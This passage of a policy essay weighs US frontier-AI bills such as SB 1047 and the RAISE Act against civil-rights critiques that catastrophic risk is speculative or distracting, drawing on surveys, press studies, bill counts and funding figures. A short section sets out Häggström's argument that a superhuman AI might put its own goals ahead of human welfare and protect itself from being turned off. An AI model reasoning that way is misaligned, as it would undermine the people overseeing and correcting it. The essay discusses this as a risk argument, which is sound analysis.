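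The groups behind the RAISE Act worked mainly on technology companies' power and children's safety. Accountable Tech (2025), which had petitioned for SB 1047, backed the bill together with youth activists. Encode AI, the youth-led organization that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, also backed it. Its vice president, Adam Billen, said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill would prevent a repeat of lawmakers' failure to act on social media. In *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025), the arts group Dance/NYC urged people to support the bill as a step toward protecting cultural workers. It told them the bill would provide third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law requires neither.

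On December 12, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, published a letter asking Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. It organized the letter with the family group ParentsTogether, and more than 150 New York parents signed, including some who had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots or social media. According to the letter, a developer would have to hold back a model that encouraged self-harm in minors until it had fixed the problem. The bill was narrower, defining "critical harm" as about 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hochul's amendments then removed the ban on risky releases.

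A separate coalition letter dated November 17, 2025, also supported RAISE. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quotes the letter and names itself as a co-signer, but does not list the other signers. Civil-rights groups may have signed, but there is no evidence that any did.

RAISE's known opponents came from industry and free-market groups. The AI Alliance told IAPP that developers cannot foresee every harmful use and would probably withhold advanced models from New York. In a letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a university research project, if advanced models were inherently dangerous. The criticism is fair because a model's danger does not depend on who trained it, but lawmakers could have answered it by removing the exemption.

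The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Legal Aid Society have no known position on either bill. None of them appeared on the advocate or community panels at the January hearing, and the RAISE campaign's press releases do not mention them. The NAACP state conference, which is separate from the Legal Defense Fund, did testify. STOP supported the New York AI Act but has no known position on RAISE.

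This silence is even weaker evidence than the missing names in California, because New York's committees do not publish comparable lists of supporters and opponents. The NYCLU was interested in the subject. In 2024 testimony that predates both bills, it recommended two others as models, the Digital Fairness Act and the BOT Act, which would cover workplace surveillance and automated management.

### Separate campaigns, overlapping sponsors

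None of the organizations that testified for the New York AI Act is among the named supporters of RAISE, but neither side appears to have attacked the other's bill. Their campaigns also peaked at different times. In late 2025, RAISE's supporters were lobbying the governor, while the New York AI Act was waiting for the next session.

*Testimony* (2026), a written statement for the January hearing, is the clearest evidence of tension. It accepted that lawmakers must regulate AI disasters, but argued that laws limited to models costing over $100 million exclude current harms to marginalized and working-class New Yorkers. It supported the New York AI Act because that bill defines risk by a system's effect on people. It treated frontier rules as insufficient but did not ask lawmakers to drop them.

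The overlap was greater among legislators. The New York State Assembly's *S01169 Summary* lists Gounardes, who wrote RAISE with Bores, as a co-sponsor of the New York AI Act, and he voted for it both times. At the hearing, he asked union witnesses whether managers were subject to the same AI surveillance as their staff. RAISE's sponsors also mentioned discrimination and civil rights in a statement from the New York State Senate opposing a federal ban on state AI laws.

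The texts also overlap in a way that could weaken protection against discrimination. The amended New York AI Act requires developers to run a program for managing discrimination risks, but exempts any developer that complies with section 1422 of the General Business Law. In the final RAISE Act, section 1422 covers reports about catastrophic risks and safety incidents. A frontier developer could therefore avoid running the program by filing reports unrelated to discrimination. The drafters may have meant section 1421, which requires a safety framework, but that framework covers only catastrophic risk. An exempt developer would still have to take reasonable care and undergo audits.

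## The argument that catastrophic AI risk is speculative

Most civil-rights groups took no position on frontier bills, but several researchers whose work they use have criticized the focus on catastrophic risk behind those bills. Timnit Gebru of DAIR, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies dwell on imagined disasters while existing software already causes people to lose jobs, benefits and sometimes their freedom. They were mostly writing about AI in general, in some cases before lawmakers introduced SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, so their criticism does not count as opposition to either bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, did use the argument against SB 1047.

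The critics argue that laws should follow documented harm, that talk of superhuman AI is marketing, that computing thresholds miss the systems that hurt people, and that the fear of catastrophe reflects the outlook of a narrow group. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### DAIR's reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The first footnote of its open letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, all four objected in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy automated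 systems.

They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those parts, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* quotes more of the statement, in which the four wrote that the letter's "hypothetical risks" were the focus of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future. They said this ideology ignored actual harms such as worker exploitation and data theft. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, and holding builders accountable for what their products generate.

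This was a demand for stricter rules on developers. SB 1047 also put its main duties on developers, although it concerned different harms.

The Future of Life Institute answered that it did care about present harms and acknowledged that AI systems of any capacity cause discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who supported the letter, argued that it was practical to take account of "black swan events", which seem unlikely but would be terrible.

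### Whether law should wait for documented harm

Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna of DAIR argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI policy must be "science-driven". They listed harms researchers had already studied, including wrongful arrests, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They dismissed much of the research behind warnings of catastrophe as junk science because outsiders could not repeat it. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems not in its training data, but nobody could check this because the company would not describe the data.

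On this view, legislators should spend their limited time on problems they can show exist. Researchers had measured discrimination by automated systems, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. In 2023 nobody could point to a mass-casualty event that an AI model had caused.

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, applied similar reasoning to SB 1047. In an August 7 letter to Senator Wiener, she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

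Her more technical objection is harder to answer. SB 1047 required developers to judge whether a model could cause a critical harm, but no standardized test could determine this with confidence, and she wrote that the guidance developers were supposed to follow did not exist yet. A developer could have run every available test in good faith and still not known whether it had complied.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied four days later that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as models that help someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid, rather than "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and he quoted the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens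 soon. On standards, Wiener pointed to a detailed federal draft and argued that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for complete clarity.

Most of Wiener's evidence was expert judgment about the near future. Such judgment is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it is weaker evidence than ProPublica's count of wrong scores.

Other fields have preventive laws. A US drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and a nuclear plant needs a license before it operates. Discrimination bills are preventive too, since AB 2930 would have barred risky tools before they rejected anyone. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that people who fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, put even more weight on prevention because they think such a system would act too quickly and cleverly for anyone to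 stop it afterwards. The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because drug regulators have established trial methods, and Lofgren complained that AI safety has nothing equivalent.

A risk can also be uncertain and still be large. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a model helps someone cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is

0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year,

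although in 99 decades out of 100 nothing would happen. The weak point is the probability. A worried person might put it at 1 in 100 and a skeptic at 1 in 10 million, which changes the expected toll from 1,000 deaths a year to one per century. For discrimination, a researcher can often measure the rate directly. The calculation therefore supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones, and Lofgren and Wiener disagreed about which kind SB 1047 contained. He called its duties modest: test the largest models, and take reasonable steps if they turn out to be dangerous. She expected developers to stop releasing open models, which smaller companies depend on.

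Waiting for evidence is also a problem because much of it would have to come from tests on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run without the developer's permission. A law requiring testing and publication of the results would produce some of the evidence that Hanna and Bender want policy to be based on.

A rule on catastrophic harm also does not prevent a rule on discrimination. Wiener told Lofgren that Congress often combines proposals into one package, while California's legislature usually weighs each bill separately. He listed nine bills on other AI harms, including AB 2930, that his colleagues were pursuing with his support. Okezue Bell made the point more broadly in a written statement to the US Senate, calling the choice between near-term and long-term risks a "false choice". Bell also argued that solving problems such as biased policing would "invariably" help make AI safe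 in the long run. That seems too optimistic, since fixing a policing tool would do little to stop a different model from helping with a weapon.

### Industry groups with the same vocabulary

In August 2024, eight business and free-market groups asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Their letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". It cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, it would do little to rule out the risk that a person could use a model to plan an attack.

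The eight groups opposed requiring developers to take reasonable care and preferred laws that punish whoever misuses a model. This was the opposite of DAIR's position, since Gebru and her co-authors wanted builders to be held responsible for their products. Hanna and Bender contrasted catastrophe with discrimination, which they wanted policymakers to address, while the eight groups contrasted it with economic growth.

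In her letter, Lofgren named discrimination as a real harm and supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster. But she also worried about startups and about companies leaving California, and she did not ask the legislature to pass AB 2930 or any other bill on the harms she called demonstrable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom about SB 1047.

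Lofgren had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words about federal guidance in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that any California approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and said the federal government should handle the issue.

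### Whose harms count as existential

In a speech in London on November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris questioned how people use the word "existential". She was due to attend a British summit on AI safety the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the man and for the father's family.

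Buolamwini gave a similar answer when IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligence. She said the "x-risk" that concerned her was "being excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems. She mentioned both autonomous weapons and systems that can "kill people slowly" by keeping them from health care, housing and work.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, said in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that if society acts only when a danger also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", it implies that the earlier victims did not matter. Mitchell made a similar point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege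 that some of us don't have."

Whittaker and Mitchell have a strong case against postponing action on present harms, but their argument does not bear on how likely a catastrophe is. A new pathogen would also harm the people Whittaker described. Harris called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action, and asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which was to write standards for testing models.

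### Superhuman AI as a sales pitch

AI companies say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, part of a 2025 report, argues that this promise is central to how they raise money. As evidence of the commercial motive, it cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

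AI Now thinks warnings of extinction and promises of utopia both serve to make flawed products look all-powerful, which attracts customers and investors. It thinks the warnings also encourage governments to treat AI as an arms race with China. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that an investment bubble has inflated the existential-risk thesis, which it calls "a speculative hypothesis" and an ideological distraction.

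The critics also worry that people who imagine a model as a mind that might rebel may forget that a company chose to build and release it. SB 1047 gave some ground for this worry, since one of its critical harms was a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious felony if a person did it. But the bill held the developer responsible for that conduct, as DAIR had asked in general terms in its statement.

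A warning can be true even when it serves a commercial motive. Meta, Google and OpenAI also all opposed SB 1047, the bill that the warnings seemed to call for. This is consistent with AI Now's account, because a company may advertise its product's power and still fight binding rules. But if companies do both, a law with penalties is a better response than disbelieving their warnings. Wiener argued that the public should not have to rely on voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce.

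Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathizes more with AI safety researchers, complains that critics seldom engage with the actual argument for existential risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, breaks it into three premises:

- it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the thinking needed to take over the world;
- people could build it in the not-too-distant future;
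- unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

Häggström supports the first premise by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible brain. He bases the third on the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since it can achieve little if someone turns it off. He admits that the third premise is "not literally proven".

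His complaint is partly unfair, because AI Now does dispute the second premise. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also points to a US government program of the 1980s that spent $1 billion pursuing general advances in AI and failed. These are reasons for doubt, though the survey dates from early 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then.

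Frontier bills depend on far fewer assumptions than Häggström's argument does. A person can use a model to attack a power grid even if the model has no goals of its own and falls well short of AGI. Cyberattacks have also caused large losses already. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion in damage without help from modern AI. The uncertain part is how much a model would add to what attackers can already do.

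### What a computing threshold leaves out

A system can harm someone using very little computing power, far less than any frontier bill's threshold. The birth calculator that predicted worse odds for Black and Latino patients dates from 2007, and Amazon began building its résumé tool in 2014.

Some arithmetic shows the distance. Suppose a company fits a simple statistical model to the 7,214 Broward County defendants in ProPublica's analysis. It uses ten facts about each person, needs about four operations per fact, and goes through the data 1,000 times:

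7,214 × 10 × 4 × 1,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10^8 operations.

SB 1047's threshold was 10^26 operations, about 350 quadrillion times as many. An ordinary laptop could do the smaller calculation almost instantly, and a court could then use the resulting score to help decide whether a defendant goes to jail.

Changing the threshold would not fix this. A threshold low enough to cover a court's risk-scoring model would also cover nearly all software, and the bill's duties would make no sense for such a model, because it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Wiener wrote that the bill intentionally focused on the largest models because they had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. Small systems need a bill based on use, like AB 2930.

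Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what the pause letter counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The threshold settled that question with a count of operations. The count is precise, but it does not measure danger, which was Newsom's point about smaller models.

### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain why people in the AI industry talk about superintelligence by examining the beliefs of those who pursue and fear AGI. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to improve human beings through technology, singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, and effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time.

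Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They believe that tradition's racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while their makers avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a supposedly all-knowing machine. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the article, DAIR presents it as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

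Tracing the history of an idea does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The label "TESCREAL" also groups people who want opposite policies, since some effective altruists campaign to slow AI down while many singularitarians want it sooner. Gebru and Torres could reply that both camps treat AGI as the most important thing in AI, and so give less attention to other concerns.

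By 2024, concern about severe AI risks extended well beyond these movements. SB 1047's supporters included SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and the National Organization for Women. Wiener quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, on the danger of leaving such technology entirely to private companies. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Three of the four signers are prominent AI researchers, and the fourth, Lawrence Lessig, is a law professor. Their standing gives the letter some weight, though researchers with similar credentials disagree with them.

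A rule based on Gebru and Torres's recommendation would restrict frontier developers more than SB 1047 would have. Nobody can write a complete safety protocol for a general-purpose model, so the rule might prevent companies from building such models.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

New evidence has made catastrophic risk less speculative for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The clearest evidence is from cryptography, which protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength.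 Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so a scheme cut from 128 bits to 64 would be about 18 quintillion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, November 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then restricted access to some of their own findings and said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026).

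These results count against some of the critics' claims about what models can do. In 2023 Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that they could reason. AI Now complained in 2025 that the industry's tests measured only the ability to answer closed-ended questions. Finding a flaw that experts had missed for two years is an open-ended task, and it could not have been done by answering at random.

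The cryptographic work shows that models have a dangerous skill, but it does not show that a disaster is likely. Nobody was hurt, HAWK was not in use, and the two companies said the weaknesses they had reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public. Defenders can also use the same skill to repair systems before criminals attack them.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. Anthropic sets thresholds for how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the company's tests would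 detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic decides when a model has reached its own thresholds, so its judgments are weak evidence for anyone who suspects it of advertising its product's power.

A randomized trial gives the skeptics better support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes how 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on practical skill, which a good written answer may not supply.

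The trial could have missed a moderate effect, though. If the two groups were the same size and half of the unaided novices completed a given task, about 66 percent of the aided novices would have had to complete it for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with untrained people, so it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill.

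Lofgren said in 2024 that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that is still true. Her word "hypothetical" no longer describes models' ability to find serious security flaws. It better describes the risk of novices acquiring biological weapons and the risk of an AI system escaping human control, where the case still rests largely on arguments like Häggström's.

### The critics in 2026

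The best-known critics have not changed their minds. Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms and hype of AI. On October 1, two months after HAWK's withdrawal, she still described AI systems as "faulty, unreliable" in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. She argued that tech leaders were lobbying to police themselves so that they would not be liable under existing laws. In November, Duran interviewed her for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) about whether the talk of superintelligence was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

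Bovell (2026), in *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*, reports that Buolamwini was still warning in April that AI could "kill us slowly" through lost opportunities and growing inequality. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from June, writes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term even when it was first used in the 1950s. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September, repeated the criticism that predictions of doom draw attention away from existing harms, including those of data centers and military AI.

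Gebru's charge of regulatory capture can still hold as models improve, since a company with a dangerous product can also try to write its own rules. Other writers on the left now take the dangers more seriously. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, called Claude Mythos Preview a "recipe for disaster". The model had found a flaw that human experts had overlooked for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. US banks were hurrying to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

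## The argument that frontier bills draw attention and money from present harms

A person can accept that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still object that campaigns about it use up attention and money needed by people whom existing software harms. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini argued the same year that treating hypothetical harms as more important shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing ones.

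These critics were writing about talk of catastrophe in general, and a frontier bill is only one result of such talk. For SB 1047 to have hurt AB 2930 in this way, the campaign for it must have taken something that AB 2930 needed. There are four candidates, and each calls for different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about catastrophe would worry less about discrimination than people who do not.
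- Press coverage: stories about discrimination would become rarer as stories about catastrophe became more common.
- Legislators' time: discrimination bills would lose hearings, staff work or votes because lawmakers were busy with frontier bills.
- Grants: foundations would move money from civil-rights groups to AI safety groups, or civil-rights groups' income would fall as the other field grew.

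Researchers have tested only the effect on public concern by experiment.

### Public concern: the Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, while SB 1047 and AB 2930 were before the California legislature. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

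One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers call "capability". They later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

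The table shows how much the existential headlines changed participants' ratings of immediate harms. If those headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
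| Impact | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers are positive, but only the +0.18 is statistically significant after the researchers adjust for the number of tests they ran. The adjustment matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three of those would appear to succeed by chance.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened. The drop of 0.42 is less than a twentieth of the scale's range, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the significance threshold. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. The drop is a reason for some caution, but a single result that failed to repeat is poor support for the distraction claim.

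The headlines about existential risk did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

### What a survey of the public leaves open

The experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines, not after following the news for a year. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score. A legislator with one hearing slot left or a foundation with a fixed budget has to prioritize. The first two experiments asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings.

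The design also does not test one way that crowding out could work. A newspaper may run a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, leaving its readers unaware of the software. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of adding a story, not of replacing one.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair reply to anyone who says that frightened citizens forget about bias, but it does not answer Buolamwini, who was talking about resources and legislators.

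No other team is known to have repeated the experiments. The review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested. It accepts the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

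### Press coverage

News articles about AI's harms have covered discrimination more often than existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published by 157 news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Discrimination or bias appeared in 13 percent of the articles and existential risks in 7.2 percent. Economic risks, such as job losses, appeared in about 25 percent.

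The researchers used a language model to sort the articles. In a sample that two of them had sorted by hand, the model put about 15 percent of the items in a clearly wrong category. Errors at that rate could shift the figures noticeably, but they would have to fall very heavily in one direction to reverse the order of discrimination and existential risk.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, gives separate figures for the United States. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2 percent of American articles, and failures and limits of AI systems in 20 percent. The breadth of both categories limits the comparison. The category for failures includes chatbots that work badly as well as machines that might wipe out humanity.

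The discrimination category also includes much coverage that civil-rights groups would not consider part of their issue. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination most, in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets. But their articles were often about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini model depicting the American founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match.

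Both studies pool almost three years of articles, so they cannot show whether one subject grew at the other's expense. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The tone became more cautious and even alarmist, which fits the critics' account. But total coverage grew so much that almost any AI-related topic got more space.

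A topic's share of coverage can fall while the number of stories about it rises. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles a year on AI, 20 of them about discrimination, and later ran 500 a year, 50 of them about discrimination. The share would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent even though the number of articles more than doubled. An advocate trying to inform the public about discrimination would be better off, but one trying to make it the main issue in AI policy would be worse off and have more reason to complain about distraction.

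### Legislators' time

The table compares the two kinds of bill with all state lawmaking on AI. The bill totals come from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The law totals are counts by researchers at New York University (NYU). The Council on Criminal Justice's *State Legislators Share Insights on Local AI Regulation* gives the count for 2024, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives those for later years. The 2025 breakdown comes from *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum that covers 210 bills that could affect private companies.

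| Year | All state AI bills and laws | Discrimination bills | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 600 bills, more than 100 laws | One broad law, in Colorado | No laws; veto of SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 1,200 bills, 159 laws | 11.7 percent of the 210 bills; no new stand-alone law | 2.9 percent of the 210 bills; laws in California and New York |
| 2026, to July 1 | 109 laws | "Near total collapse" of broad protection; Colorado's law cut back | A "handful" of bills; one through the legislature, in Illinois |

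In 2025, legislators introduced about four discrimination bills for every frontier bill, or roughly 25 against six or seven. The exact ratio depends on the categories. Counting bills on AI in employment as discrimination bills, and a separate "AI safety" category as frontier bills, gives 21.3 percent against 8.3 percent, although many employment bills have other aims. Gluck and colleagues also left out bills that dealt only with housing or education, two of the subjects civil-rights groups care about most, so their count of discrimination bills is probably too low.

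Six or seven frontier bills nationwide could not have filled many legislative calendars, but the number of bills is a crude measure of time, since one bitterly fought bill can take longer than fifty that fail without a fight. SB 1047 was bitterly fought, and DAIR's Alex Hanna complained about the noise around it. Even so, AB 2930 got its committee hearings that summer, and the New York Senate passed both of its bills on a single day.

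Reports by state AI committees also indicate legislators' priorities. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares these reports with research papers on human-computer interaction and related subjects. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the papers. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones was discussed in 48 percent of the papers but in none of the reports. Many of the reports did discuss algorithmic bias, often recommending transparency as a remedy. This is evidence against the claim that fear of rogue AI has drawn lawmakers' attention away from bias, though the reports may have covered other catastrophic risks, such as weapons.

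If another subject has displaced algorithmic discrimination on state agendas, it is more likely to be chatbots than frontier models. According to Brennen, state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14 of them. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed, because President Trump said in his December 2025 order against state AI laws that child-safety rules should be spared.

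Connecticut comes closest to having replaced a broad bill on high-risk AI with frontier legislation. In 2025 its Senate cut the broad bill down mostly to transparency rules before passing it, and it still did not become law. In 2026, after two such failures, the legislature instead adopted SB 5, which covers chatbots, young people's safety and frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). That order of events counts against the claim that frontier legislation displaced the broad approach. The frontier part of SB 5 was also small. Brennen describes it as whistleblower protection for developers' employees, with no duty to assess risks or report incidents.

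No committee chair or staff member is known to have put a discrimination bill aside to work on a frontier bill. Such a case would be direct evidence that frontier bills crowd out discrimination bills.

### Grants

The difference in money is much larger. The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

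Other AI safety funders are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its 2026 estimates total about $1.8 billion, but this counts some money twice because some funders give through others.

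Civil-rights and public-interest groups rely on older, general-purpose foundations. Ten of these, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced a joint initiative, Humanity AI, in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year program, or an average of $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, 70 percent of Humanity AI's five-year budget.

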